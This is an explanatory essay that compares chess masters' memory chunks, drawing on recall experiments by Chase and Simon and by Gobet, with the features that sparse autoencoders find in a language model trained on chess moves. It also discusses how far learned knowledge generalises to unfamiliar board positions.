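# Chess Recall, Chunks and the Interpretation of Neural Networks

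## What is being compared, and what terms does the comparison need?

A chess master can look at a position from an unfamiliar game for five seconds and then set up most of it from memory on an empty board. The standard explanation is that the master has learned thousands of groups of pieces through years of practice, and so can remember a board of two dozen pieces as a handful of these groups, which psychologists call chunks. Chase and Simon (1973) tried to isolate and measure chunks in *Perception in Chess*, and chess has been a model case of expert memory ever since.

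A similar-looking observation comes from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied a small language model trained only on the written moves of chess games. The model receives text like "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3" and predicts what comes next, without ever receiving a board. The researchers trained another network, a sparse autoencoder, to break the model's internal numbers down into a short list of active components. A researcher can use a simple rule to rebuild the position from that list, with some errors.

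In both cases, someone reconstructs a board from a modest number of learned parts. The chess master does this with the board out of sight. In the network's case, a researcher does the reconstruction, while the model still only predicts the next move and has the full list of moves in its input throughout. How deep the similarity goes therefore depends on what the parts are, and describing them requires terms from both fields.

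### Memory, counted in chunks

Short-term memory holds a few items for a few seconds, such as a phone number between reading and dialling it. Long-term memory holds an enormous amount of learned information for years. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller argued that short-term memory can hold roughly seven items, almost regardless of how much information each one contains. He called these items chunks. A familiar word is one chunk, but the same letters in scrambled order might be six or seven.

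Gobet, Lloyd-Kelly and Lane (2016), in *What's in a Name?*, give an example of the kind Miller used. The string 0000011110010011 is too long for most people to repeat after one hearing. Converted from binary to decimal, it becomes 1939, which is only four digits to remember. Someone who knows that the Second World War started in that year can remember it as a single item. Knowledge from long-term memory packs more into each slot of short-term memory, while the number of slots stays the same.

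Recoding digits like this is deliberate, and the person doing it can explain the method. Gobet and colleagues distinguish it from automatic chunking, which happens unconsciously and continuously as someone gains experience in a field. Chess chunks are thought to be automatic, so a master cannot just list them, and researchers have to infer them from evidence such as pauses and eye movements. Gobet and colleagues define a chunk as a set of elements with strong associations to one another and weak associations to the elements of other chunks. In chess, the elements are pieces on particular squares.

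Chase and Simon also proposed that short-term memory holds labels rather than the pieces themselves. Each label locates a chunk in long-term memory, and the player retrieves the pieces from there. This gives a quick estimate of chunk size. If short-term memory has room for about five labels, and a master can place twenty or more pieces, each label has to stand for four or five pieces. The figure of five is an assumption taken from general research on memory. Later researchers have argued for fewer labels (the subtitle of *Chunks in expert memory* gives four, "or is it two?"), which would mean bigger chunks.

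*Appendix C. Algebraic Notation*, part of the rules of the international chess federation (FIDE), names each square with a letter and a number. The letters a to h run from left to right as White sees the board, and the numbers 1 to 8 run from White's side to Black's. Capital letters stand for pieces, with N for the knight because K is the king, so "Nf3" records a knight moving to f3. A board-state property, as Karvonen and colleagues use the term, is a statement about a position that is either true or false, such as "There is a knight on f3."

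A player's Elo rating measures skill. It goes up with wins and down with losses, and changes more when the result is a surprise. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) gives 1200 as the rating of an intermediate player in the US Chess Federation and 2100 as that of a local champion, and warns that online ratings run significantly higher. The federation's master title starts at 2200. The psychologist Fernand Gobet told Chess Life (2018) that the rating's precise, up-to-date measure of skill is one reason so much research on expertise uses chess.

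### Reading a network's activations

A neural network works in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers it computes while processing an input are its activations. In the chess model that Karvonen and colleagues studied, the list at each point in the text is 512 numbers long, and we can picture it as an arrow, $\mathbf{x}$, in 512-dimensional space. The model is a transformer, the design behind most current language models, and in a transformer this running list is called the residual stream. Litman describes it as a shared channel that the parts of each layer read from and add to.

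A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Researchers usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that the further $\mathbf{x}$ reaches in that direction, the more strongly the property is present. Much interpretability work relies on this assumption.

A researcher who already knows which property to look for can use a linear probe. The researcher collects activations from many positions, labels each one according to whether there is a knight on f3, and fits a weight for each of the 512 numbers so that the weighted sum is high when the knight is there and low when it isn't. If the same weights also work on new positions, the information is present in the activations in a simple form. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used probes on DeepMind's self-taught chess program to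 study when in training, and where in the network, human chess concepts appear. A probe can test only for properties that someone has thought to look for, and it doesn't show whether the network uses the information.

Researchers use probes instead of reading the 512 numbers one at a time because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A chess model could easily need to do this. There are twelve kinds of piece (six white, six black) and 64 squares, which makes 768 properties of the "knight on f3" type alone. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, so if the model gives each of the 768 properties a direction, some of the directions must overlap.

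Overlap does little harm as long as few features are active at once. For example, an activation of two numbers can represent three features as arrows of length 1, drawn on a plane at 120 degrees to each other. If one feature is active, a measurement along its own arrow gives 1 and a measurement along either of the others gives −½, so a positive reading identifies the active feature. With two active, each of their arrows gives ½ and the third gives −1, so the sign still shows which features are active. With all three active, the arrows cancel and the activation is zero, the same as when none is active. Chess positions have few active features, since there are at most 32 pieces and so at most 32 of the 768 facts can be true together.

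The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo superposition without labels. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), a study of the open-source chess network Leela Chess Zero, gives this as the reason for using such methods. An SAE approximates every activation as a sum of a few arrows from a large dictionary. In the notation of Karvonen and colleagues:

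$$\mathbf{x} \approx \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{b}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation, and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is entry $i$ in the dictionary, an arrow of length 1. Each dictionary entry is an SAE feature. The number $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the strength of entry $i$ for this activation; it is never negative, and for most entries it is zero. The last term, $\mathbf{b}$, is an offset that is the same for every input. If entries 17 and 240 were the only active ones in some position, with strengths 2 and 0.5, the activation would be roughly twice arrow 17, plus half of arrow 240, plus the offset.

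One half of the SAE, the encoder, computes the strengths from $\mathbf{x}$. The other half, the decoder, adds up the arrows. Writing $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ for the resulting approximation, training adjusts both halves to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2 + \lambda\,\lVert \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) \rVert_1\,\big]$$

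The $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over all the activations in the training data. The first term in the brackets is the reconstruction error, which is the distance between the real activation and its approximation (squared in some versions). The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the strengths for this activation multiplied by $\lambda$, a number the researcher chooses. Switching on an entry therefore lowers the total only if it cuts the error by more than it adds to the penalty, and a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer entries active. The arrows must have length 1 because otherwise the strengths could shrink towards zero while the arrows grew to compensate, and the penalty would have no effect.

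The aim is to limit the number of active entries, but that number changes in jumps, which makes it unsuitable for the gradual adjustments of ordinary training. The sum of the entries' strengths is a workable substitute.

No term in the loss rewards an entry for matching a knight, a threat or anything else a player would recognise. Researchers find out what an entry responds to after training, by checking which positions activate it. Chess suits this work because candidate answers are much easier to write down and check than they are with ordinary language.

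### Who draws the comparison

In *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) make the most direct proposal. They start from the idea that people cope with large amounts of sensory input by picking out recurring patterns and treating each as a whole. They then propose the reflection hypothesis, that the activity inside a well-trained network mirrors the regularities in its training data. If so, the activity should itself contain recurring patterns, and researchers could interpret a network by finding them. Wu and colleagues call these patterns chunks as well, and use the term "neural chunk" to mean a state that some subset of the network's neurons repeatedly returns to.

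The chess work plays a small part in Wu and colleagues' proposal. *Perception in Chess* is one of eight works they cite for a single sentence about how people turn the sensory stream into entities, relations and events. Their own tests use letter sequences and language models, not chess. The proposal also contains two ideas that are easily confused. One is that a network's activity comes in chunks. The other is that chunking, as a human skill, is a good way for researchers to make sense of a mass of numbers, which could be true even if the numbers have no natural divisions. Experiments on people looking at chessboards bear only indirectly on either idea.

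Duggal, Ramanna and Vassiliades (2026), in *Atomic Units of X*, begin from the same psychology but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They hold that intelligence depends on stable, reusable building blocks, and their first example is the chess player's chunks. In their view, language models have only "soft atoms", which are approximate concepts that the model assembles anew in each context. These concepts have no lasting identity to which new evidence could be attached, and no explicit rules about which combinations are valid. They propose that the model work with a separate, permanent library of concepts. Their data come from the issue trackers and mailing lists of three software projects, so their position on what networks contain is not based on measurements of networks.

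Their contrast may also be less sharp than it seems. A feature's strength changes with the context, but if features are directions, those directions stay fixed once training ends, much as a master's chunks stay in long-term memory between games. The point about attaching new evidence is harder to answer, because a master keeps learning from each game and a network with fixed weights does not.

### Whose unit?

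Psychologists already use the word "chunk" to mean different things. Gobet and colleagues point out that in ACT-R, a computer model of the mind, a chunk is a piece of factual knowledge, while in a rival model, Soar, it is a rule for acting. In CHREST, a model that has simulated chess memory, it is a node in long-term memory. They complain that researchers cite all of these together as if they were one thing. Applying the word to neural networks adds to the risk of confusion, and the word "unit" is at least as likely to confuse.

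For example, when White castles kingside, the king lands on g1 and the rook on f1, usually behind pawns on f2, g2 and h2. These five pieces stand together in a great many games.

A master may store the group as one chunk. This is a claim about the master's long-term memory, and the evidence for it is behaviour, such as placing the five pieces in quick succession.

The chess network may also have learned one of several things about the group. It might have a single direction for "castled king", or five separate directions, one for each piece on its square, with nothing linking them. In either case, a researcher could recover the same five pieces from the activations.

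The dictionary that a researcher's SAE learns can differ from what the network has learned. Suppose the network uses five separate directions, at right angles to one another, each with strength 1 when the castled formation is on the board. An SAE with five matching entries would reconstruct this perfectly, with strengths that add up to 5. An SAE with one entry along the combined direction would also reconstruct it perfectly, with a strength of $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24. The error is the same, but the sparsity penalty is less than half as large. Training can therefore favour a single "castled king" entry although the network contains no such unit. That entry would look very much like a master's chunk, but the resemblance would come from that penalty. In practice the pieces also appear apart, so the outcome will depend on how often they do and on how many entries the dictionary has.

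In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) mark this gap in their notation, writing $\mathbf{f}_j$ for the directions that the network is supposed to use and $\mathbf{d}_j$ for the SAE's estimates of them. (Their $\mathbf{f}_j$ is a direction, unlike the strength $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ in the equation above.) They call the assumption that training aligns the two a "fundamental premise" of the method, but a low loss does not guarantee that alignment, as the castling example shows.

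A neural chunk depends on both the network and the analyst. The network produces the activity, but in the version that Wu and colleagues use when they have labels, a tolerance setting determines which neurons belong to the chunk and how close the activity must come to the average state to count as a return to it. Similarly, psychologists do not observe chunks in long-term memory directly, and their list of a chess master's chunks depends on a rule for dividing a series of hand movements into groups.

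## What do chess players recall after a few seconds, and how are chunks identified?

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared how stronger and weaker chess players choose a move. Masters considered about as many moves as weaker players and looked about as far ahead, but they did much better on a memory test. De Groot showed his players unfamiliar positions from master games for between 2 and 15 seconds, then asked them to rebuild each position from memory on another board. Gobet (1998) reports in *Expert Memory* that de Groot's grandmaster placed 93% of the pieces correctly after two to five seconds, while the weakest player, roughly a strong club player, barely reached 50%. Chase and Simon put the typical score of de Groot's grandmasters and masters at 23 or 24 pieces out of 25.

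Scores like these show that masters know something useful, but not what form the knowledge takes. A master might recognise groups of pieces, or might remember a general description of the position and fill in the details that usually go with it. Players can also place many pieces correctly by guessing. De Groot found that setting up the average master-game position gets more than 44% of the pieces right. Chase and Simon wanted a method that would show where one remembered group ended and the next began.

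### Three players, two tasks

Chase and Simon tested a master, a Class A player (a strong club player, two grades below master) and a beginner. Each sat at an empty board with a set of pieces beside it. A second board, about six inches to the left behind a partition, showed the position. In the recall task, the experimenters removed the partition for five seconds, then replaced it, and the player set up whatever they could remember. If there were mistakes, the experimenters cleared the player's board and showed the same position for another five seconds, repeating this until the player got everything right. In the copy task, the partition stayed off, and the player copied the position as fast as possible, looking across as often as necessary. Chase and Simon filmed both tasks so they could time every placement to within a tenth of a second.

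In middle-game positions, which had 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly after the first look, the Class A player about eight and the beginner about four. The master needed three or four looks to get the whole board right, and the beginner once needed 14. In endgames, which had 12 to 15 pieces, the scores were closer, at about eight, seven and four. The master's advantage came from the first look, since on each of the next few he added about four pieces while the others added five or six, although they had more left to add.

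The master's sixteen pieces were well short of 23 or 24, and Chase and Simon suspected that their choice of positions was the reason. De Groot had used only quiet positions from grandmaster games. Some of theirs came from games between weaker players or were taken halfway through an exchange of pieces, and the master complained that some looked "unreasonable". So they tried nine more positions, from a book of puzzles based on master games, with no exchanges under way. The master now got 81% of the pieces right, the Class A player 49% and the beginner 33%, compared with 62%, 34% and 18% before. The master recognised four of the nine positions, always within a second, but he scored only slightly better on those (83%) than on the rest (79%).

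Chase and Simon also scattered the pieces of real positions over the board at random. On these random positions, all three players scored lower than the beginner had on game positions, and the stronger players did no better than the beginner. Chase and Simon concluded that the master's short-term memory was as limited as anyone else's, and that his advantage on game positions had to come from recognising structure in them.

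### From pauses to chunks

The copy task supplied the first measure of a chunk. Chase and Simon assumed that a player who can look back at any time will take in one chunk per glance, so they counted the pieces placed after the same glance as one chunk. Players seldom took more than two seconds between two pieces from the same glance. When they looked back at the position between pieces, the gap averaged 2.8 seconds for the master, 3.2 for the Class A player and 3.5 for the beginner.

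Players cannot look back at the original position in the recall task, so Chase and Simon could use only the timing of placements to identify chunks. They treated a gap of more than two seconds as a boundary between chunks. If a player places six pieces with gaps of 0.5, 0.8, 3.1, 1.2 and 0.9 seconds, the 3.1-second gap divides them into two chunks of three. In one of the puzzle positions, the master's placements divided into groups of eight, four, five, three and three. The proposed explanation is that finding a new chunk in long-term memory takes about two seconds, whereas each further piece of the same chunk takes only a few tenths of a second. Earlier experiments on mental arithmetic had given similar times.

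A rule like this will divide any series of hand movements into groups, whether or not the groups mean anything. Chase and Simon therefore compared the groups with what was on the board. For each piece, they noted how it related to the piece placed just before it: whether one attacked the other, whether one defended the other, whether they stood on adjacent squares, whether they had the same colour, and whether they were the same type of piece. These five relations can occur in 16 combinations, including no relation at all. As a baseline, Chase and Simon counted how often each combination occurs among all possible pairs of pieces in the positions. The results for two of the combinations on game positions show the pattern:

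| Relation between consecutive pieces | Same glance (copy) | Gap up to 2 s (recall) | New glance (copy) | Gap over 2 s (recall) | All pairs (chance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 3.1% | 20.3% | 25.8% | 32.0% |
| Defence, adjacency, colour and type | 23.0% | 17.9% | 0.9% | 2.6% | 1.6% |

Almost all the pairs in the second row come from pawn chains, which are diagonal lines of pawns that defend one another. These pairs are rare on the board but make up about a fifth of the pairs within chunks.

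The full profile for each column has 16 numbers. The same-glance and short-gap profiles have a correlation of .89, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 that they have no such relationship. The new-glance and long-gap profiles also correlate with each other (.91), and both correlate with chance (.81 and .87). The two within-chunk profiles, same-glance and short-gap, have almost no correlation with chance. These results are the main evidence for the two-second rule, because they show that dividing the pieces by glance or by time picks out pieces that are related in the same ways.

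We can learn little about expertise from these relations, however, because the master's profile correlated .95 with the beginner's in both tasks. In recall, the master's chunks were larger, averaging 2.5 pieces, compared with 2.1 for the Class A player and 1.9 for the beginner. The difference was clearest in the first chunk recalled from a middle-game position, which averaged 3.8 pieces for the master, 2.6 for the Class A player and 2.4 for the beginner. The master also recalled more chunks (7.7 per middle-game position, against 5.7 and 5.3), although Chase and Simon had expected everyone to recall the same number. They suggested that he might organise chunks into larger structures, or that some of his "chunks" were good guesses about where pieces ought to stand.

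The master's chunks were mostly stereotyped. Chase and Simon found 77 chunks of two or more pieces in his recall of 14 positions, and all but 17 fell into three overlapping categories: pawn chains, castled kings, and clusters of pieces of one colour. They also found some sign of more abstract grouping. Of the 18 strong attacks they identified in the positions, 11 had at least two of the attacking pieces in the same chunk, usually without the pieces under attack.

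Pawns are a problem for the method. The shortest gaps came almost entirely from players who had picked up several pawns or rooks at once and set them down in quick succession, while fetching a new piece from the side of the board generally took at least a second. A player who grabs four pawns may already know where all four go, but the speed of placing them depends partly on already having them in hand. Chase and Simon repeated the experiment with players naming the squares aloud, and again with players writing the pieces on a diagram, and report that the results stayed the same.

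Other researchers tested chunks by changing how the pieces were presented, so they didn't have to infer the groups from how players placed pieces by hand. In 1974 Neil Charness dictated positions one piece at a time. Players remembered most when he grouped the pieces by Chase and Simon's relations, less when he went column by column, and least when he used a random order. In 1976 Peter Frey and Peter Adesman built up positions on slides, adding about four pieces every two seconds. Players who saw the pieces arrive in chunks recalled more than those who saw them arrive in columns, and more than those who saw the complete position for the same 12 seconds. If the groups were only a by-product of how people put pieces on a board, presenting the pieces in those groups should not have helped.

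### What happens when the pieces are shuffled

Masters lose much of their recall advantage when the pieces are placed at random. De Groot and his students found no advantage for such positions in Amsterdam in 1964 but, as Gobet recounts in *Memory for the Meaningless* (1998), thought the result too obvious to publish. Textbooks have long repeated that the advantage disappears, but later work shows that a small one remains.

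The correction began with CHREST, a computer program Gobet and Herbert Simon were developing that learns chunks by scanning master games. As it learned more chunks, it became better at recalling game positions, as intended. It also became slightly better at recalling random positions, which worried them because it contradicted the famous finding that masters have no advantage on these. But the program was working correctly. When 25 pieces are scattered over a board, some occasionally form a familiar group by chance, and a program that has learned more groups will recognise more of them. Chunking theory had therefore always implied that masters would have a small advantage on random positions.

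Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, found 13 published experiments that had shown truly random positions of at least 20 pieces for ten seconds or less. The strongest group did better than the weakest in 12 of them. If skill made no difference, each experiment would be like a coin toss, and the probability of 12 or more heads in 13 tosses is $(13+1)/2^{13}$, or about .0017. The exception was Chase and Simon's original experiment, in which the beginner placed about 3 pieces, the Class A player 2.5 and the master 2.

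Most of the individual experiments had not found a statistically significant difference, which isn't surprising, since the effect is small and they had between 3 and 40 participants. Players rated 400 points higher place about one more piece from a random position, compared with about five more from a game position. Masters place an average of 5.5 pieces from a random position, and the weakest players place 2.6.

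Masters don't seem to simply guess more often. If they did, they should also put more pieces on wrong squares, and in Gobet and Simon's own data they didn't. With five seconds to look at random positions, masters made an average of 1.0 such errors, experts (the grade between master and Class A) 3.1 and Class A players 3.4, although these differences were not significant.

CHREST also gets the size of the effect roughly right. Gobet ran versions of the program with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 entries in long-term memory to represent Class A players, experts and masters. With room for four chunks in short-term memory, these versions recalled 10.5%, 15.6% and 20.3% of the pieces on random positions, compared with 11.7%, 17.0% and 23.7% for human players. The program sizes correspond only loosely to the human grades, so the rising trend is better evidence than the closeness of any one pair of numbers.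 Familiar chunks that appear by chance may not fully explain the effect. Masters also know the geometry of the board better, such as which squares are a knight's move apart, and that could help them remember a pair of pieces they have never seen together.

Masters' small advantage on random positions is hard to explain if they remember only high-level descriptions, such as the opening or the plan, because a shuffled board has neither. It also makes random positions a less pure test of general memory than Chase and Simon had assumed. Other evidence, however, supports their conclusion that masters do not have better general memory. In the 1920s, three Soviet psychologists, Djakow, Petrowski and Rudik, gave top masters a battery of tests and found them superior only when the material involved chess.

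### Larger chunks, and fewer of them

The 1973 estimates of chunk size depended on a single master, who was in his forties and out of practice. He had to pick up the pieces by hand, and a hand holds four or five. A player recalling a chunk of ten would have to reach for more pieces partway through, and the pause could be mistaken for a boundary between chunks.

*Expert Chess Memory* (Gobet and Simon, 1998) repeated both tasks on a computer with 26 players, including five masters. The players selected each piece separately with a mouse, so they couldn't pick up several at once. To make the gaps comparable with the earlier ones, Gobet and Simon subtracted the time each player spent moving the selected piece to its square. In the copy task, 79.5% of the adjusted gaps within a glance were under two seconds, compared with 1.1% of those between glances. The relations between consecutive pieces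 were also much the same as in 1973.

Gobet and Simon then defined chunks without using time, putting two consecutive pieces in the same chunk if they shared at least two relations. In recall of game positions, this definition and the two-second rule agreed on 74% of placements. Two seconds is therefore a reasonable dividing line on average. It is much less reliable for listing one player's chunks on one board, because the two definitions classify about a quarter of the placements differently. Gobet and Simon accept that the method has serious difficulties for dividing a position into exact chunks.

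Gobet and Simon also tested which relations predict how quickly one piece follows another within a chunk. Colour, type and adjacency did, while attack and defence added nothing significant. They argue that these three properties matter in the game itself, so chunks may still reflect chess knowledge even though someone who had never learned the rules could group pieces by colour, shape and closeness. Attacks are also rare, occurring in only 2.3% of pairs, so they have little chance to affect the average.

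The masters' chunks were far larger than in 1973. The largest chunk in a recalled position typically had 16.8 pieces, and a few recalls consisted of a single chunk. The new equipment might have caused this, or the players might have been better, since these masters recalled 92% of the pieces in game positions.

To separate the two explanations, Gobet and Gary Clarkson had the same 12 people use both a physical board and a computer (*Chunks in expert memory*). Four were masters, four were Class B players (one grade below Class A) and four were novices. The table compares the masters' recall of game positions in all three experiments.

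| Experiment | Equipment | Typical largest chunk, in pieces | Chunks per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chase and Simon | Physical board | 5 | 7.7, counting single pieces |
| Gobet and Simon | Computer | 16.8 | About 2.5 (all players) |
| *Chunks in expert memory* | Physical board | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| *Chunks in expert memory* | Computer | 14.8 | Under 3 |

Part of the drop in the last column comes from a change in counting. The later experiments did not count pieces placed on their own, because these are often guesses. By that count, the master in the 1973 study had 77 chunks in 14 positions, or 5.5 per position, not far from the 4.5 that Gobet and Clarkson's masters produced on a physical board.

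The equipment explains most of the remaining difference. Gobet and Clarkson's players recalled the same percentage of pieces on the physical board as on the computer, so they had the same information available and only placed the pieces in groups of different sizes. Gobet and Clarkson think that players split large chunks on the physical board because a hand can hold only a few pieces. The results for random positions fit this explanation, because those chunks were small enough to hold in one hand and their number stayed at about two or fewer even on the physical board. They conclude that short-term memory holds at most about three chunks, and perhaps only two, and that a master's chunk can contain up to 15 pieces.

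The computer might introduce its own distortion, though, because a player could search memory for the next chunk while still moving the last piece, which would hide the pause between chunks. Gobet and Simon replied that this would even out all the gaps and blur the chunks, and that it wouldn't explain why masters in particular had such large ones. Masters were no quicker with the mouse. These are fair answers, but they don't establish that 15 pieces are stored as one unit, because a master who retrieved three related chunks in quick succession would leave the same record. *Chunks in expert memory* allows for this possibility and grants that the method can't detect the smaller parts from which a large chunk may be built.

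The computer also weakened the assumption that players take in one chunk per glance. Players copying from the screen tended to study the position for a long time and then place many pieces. Some glances lasted up to 45 seconds, which is long enough to learn something new. Gobet and Clarkson therefore analysed glances of under three seconds separately. Even in these, 67% of the masters' chunks had at least four pieces, compared with 41% for Class B players and 12% for novices. Chunk size did not increase with looking time in these short glances, but it did in longer ones, so the short glances are better evidence of groups that the players already knew.

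Asking players directly which pieces belonged together gave less clear results. At the end of the experiment, Gobet and Clarkson had everyone draw rings around these groups. For game positions, the rings held 3.9 pieces on average, while the chunks from the copy task held 9.8. Most rings fitted inside a chunk, but only about a third of the chunks fitted inside a ring. Earlier studies had found better agreement. In a 1978 study, Michelene Chi found that players took about three seconds to place the next piece when it was in a different ringed group, and about half that when it was in the same group. Gobet and Clarkson's players varied widely in how they drew the rings, and many had lost interest after 28 positions.

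### Remembering several boards

The original chunking theory has a more basic problem than chunk size. According to the theory, learning a new chunk takes about eight seconds, so a player who looks at a board for five seconds can store almost nothing new in long-term memory and has only a handful of labels in short-term memory. If anything else then occupies short-term memory, the player should lose those labels and forget the position.

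In 1976, Charness made players wait 30 seconds before rebuilding the position, and gave some of them another task in the meantime. Their scores fell by only 6 to 8%. Even finding the best move in a different chess position lowered scores only slightly.

Gobet and Simon showed players up to five positions in a row, for five seconds each, and then asked them to rebuild them all. As the number of boards increased, players placed a smaller percentage of the pieces correctly but more pieces in total. Most players can manage four or five boards before accuracy drops below about 60%. Five boards of 25 pieces at 60% accuracy make 75 correct pieces, whereas a generous reading of the original theory, with seven chunks of five pieces, predicts only 35. After Gobet and Simon trained one player to link each position with the name of a famous player, that player rebuilt up to nine boards with more than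 70% accuracy and placed as many as 160 pieces correctly.

*Five Seconds or Sixty?*, a later paper by Gobet and Simon, cites the interference and multiple-board results as evidence that parts of the original model, which Simon had helped create, "were wrong".

Larger chunks could account for the 75 pieces, since one 15-piece chunk per board would be enough. But the larger a group is, the less often exactly the same group recurs, so a master would need to know an enormous number of 15-piece chunks to recognise one on nearly every board.

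Template theory, which Gobet and Simon proposed in 1996, avoids this by letting part of a large chunk vary. A template has a fixed core of pieces and some open slots. For a familiar opening, the core might be a castled king and a certain pawn formation, and one slot might hold the square of a bishop, which varies from game to game. The player recognises the type of position, recalls the core, and then fills in the bishop's square. Building the template takes years of learning, but filling a slot takes less than a second. The filled slots are part of long-term memory, so the player needs to keep track of only one template per board. A template can also contain links to plans, likely moves and the name of the opening.

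The theory counts a template and the contents of its slots as one chunk, so it predicts the very large chunks that appeared on the computer. It limits short-term memory to three chunks, which can't cover five boards even at one template per board, so some of the boards must leave a trace in long-term memory. In the multiple-board experiments, players remembered the first and last boards best, which Gobet takes as a sign that both kinds of memory contribute. The theory has more trouble explaining Charness's result. Gobet suggests that a template stays active for a while after its label has left short-term memory, but CHREST did not yet include such a mechanism in 1998.

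Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed another solution in 1995, called long-term working memory. They based it on people who train themselves to remember long strings of digits or restaurant orders. These people prepare a set of memory cues in advance, known as a retrieval structure, and attach each new item to one of the cues. Places along a familiar route are a traditional set of cues. The items go straight into long-term memory, where distraction does little to disrupt them. For chess, Ericsson and Kintsch suggested that the retrieval structure corresponds to a mental board, so that an expert could store each piece at its own square. They added that experts also connect the pieces to patterns they already know.

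Both theories let experts store information quickly in long-term memory, but a mental board of 64 squares is ready for any position, whereas a player can use a template only after recognising the type of position. Gobet compares the theories on several sets of data, and random positions provide the simplest test. If masters had a slot ready for every square, they should do well even when the pieces are shuffled, but they place only five or six. They should also find endgames easy because there are few pieces to store, yet the master in the 1973 study placed about eight out of 12 to 15. Speed is also a problem, because storing all 32 pieces in five seconds allows about 160 milliseconds per piece, while the other memory experts that Ericsson studied need at least a second per item. In one experiment, masters placed about 70% of the pieces correctly after seeing a game position for one second.

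The Finnish psychologist Pertti Saariluoma gave players more time. He dictated games at two seconds per move to masters who could not see a board. After 15 moves they could locate the pieces almost perfectly, both in real games and in games made of random legal moves. When the moves were random and could break the rules, they got less than 20% right. Recognition of familiar groups explains this difference better than a mental board with a slot for each square, which should handle all three types of game. Random legal moves disturb the starting position slowly, so many familiar groups stay in place for a while.

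Gobet co-authored template theory, so he is assessing a rival theory here. He acknowledges that Ericsson and Kintsch's account can also be read as saying that experts attach whole patterns, rather than single pieces, to the retrieval structure. That version fits most of the same data by making recall depend on recognising patterns, so the retrieval structure itself explains much less.

According to the Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power*, David Lane and Yu-Hsuan Chang argue that familiar patterns cannot account for all of the experts' advantage, and that some of it comes from strategic knowledge. Two positions can call for the same strategic idea without sharing any visible arrangement of pieces. Template theory can explain some of this, because templates include links to plans and a player can sometimes reach a template through a strategic description. But players still reach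 templates mainly by recognizing particular pieces on particular squares, which would not work for two boards that share only an idea.

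## How closely is what is learned tied to the positions practised?

The mirror image of the castled king on g1, behind pawns on f2, g2 and h2, is a king on b1 behind pawns on a2, b2 and c2. In both groups, the pawns shield the king and the king defends all three pawns. A player who has learned those relations could use a single chunk for both groups, while a player who has learned which pieces stand on which squares would need two.

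Knowing how pieces relate to each other should help a player on any board where those relations occur, while knowing which squares they usually occupy should help only on boards like the ones the player has studied. Similarly, a network trained on millions of games might have learned the rules of chess or only where the pieces usually stand. Researchers have tested people and networks by giving them boards unlike those they practised on.

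### Fifty thousand chunks, or far fewer

In 1973, Herbert Simon and Kevin Gilmartin wrote a program that learned chess chunks and used them to rebuild positions. Extrapolating from its performance gave an estimate that a master knows about 50,000 chunks, roughly the number of words a college-educated person knows. Simon and his colleagues meant this only as an order of magnitude, but other researchers have cited the number ever since.

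The psychologist Dennis Holding thought the estimated number of chunks was too high. Gobet and Simon summarise his two reasons in *Recall of random and distorted chess positions* (1996). First, one chunk could represent the same group of pieces in either White or Black, which would halve the total. Second, one chunk could represent a group wherever it appears on the board, which would reduce the total further. The first reason was mistaken, because the 1973 program already stored identical White and Black groups as one chunk. The second depends on whether chunks include location.

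Location matters in chess because the same group of pieces can have different moves available on different squares. If a white pawn on d2 defends a bishop on e3 and the board is otherwise empty, the bishop can move to nine squares. If the pawn is on g6 and the bishop on h7, the pawn still defends the bishop, but the bishop can move to only one square. Location also matters in the recall task, since a player who remembers only that a pawn defended a bishop doesn't know where to put them. If a chunk didn't include location, the player would have to store it separately, which takes time.

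### Moving the pieces without scattering them

Scattering the pieces at random destroys both their relations and their locations, so random positions can't show which of the two recall depends on. Pertti Saariluoma instead divided a game position into four quarters, swapped two of them, and showed the result for five seconds to players ranging from Class C (two grades below Class A) to expert. The players remembered the untouched quarters well, though not as well as they remembered an intact game position. They remembered the swapped quarters even less well than random positions. When Saariluoma moved all four quarters, recall fell close to the level for random positions.

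The pieces inside a swapped quarter keep their relations to one another, so the result suggests these relations are not enough. But a swapped quarter is easy to spot because it puts White's pieces where Black's normally stand, so players may have spent their five seconds on the part of the board that looked normal.

Saariluoma's second set of experiments avoided this problem. He built hybrid positions by combining quarters of the board from four different games, leaving each quarter in its original place. Players recalled the hybrids about as well as real game positions. A hybrid has no single opening or plan behind it, so players evidently don't need an overall description of a position to recall it well. This fits slightly poorly with template theory, in which a master's best recall depends on recognising the type of position, although ordinary chunks within each quarter could explain the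 result.

Swapping quarters also breaks the relations between pieces on opposite sides of a cut. Gobet and Simon wanted to change locations while keeping every relation, so they used reflections. Reflecting the board left to right moves a king from g1 to b1 and every other piece to its mirror-image square. Reflecting it top to bottom and exchanging the colours swaps White's and Black's arrangements. They used four versions of each position: the original, one reflected left to right, one reflected top to bottom, and one reflected both ways. Reflection doesn't change which side is winning, except in the rare case where a player can still castle. It does reverse the direction of some relations, so a piece that was defended from the left is now defended from the right.

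A left-right reflection produces boards that players seldom see, because it moves most kings to the queenside. Gobet and Simon checked 10,500 games and found that after 20 moves only 10% of White kings and 6% of Black kings stood there.

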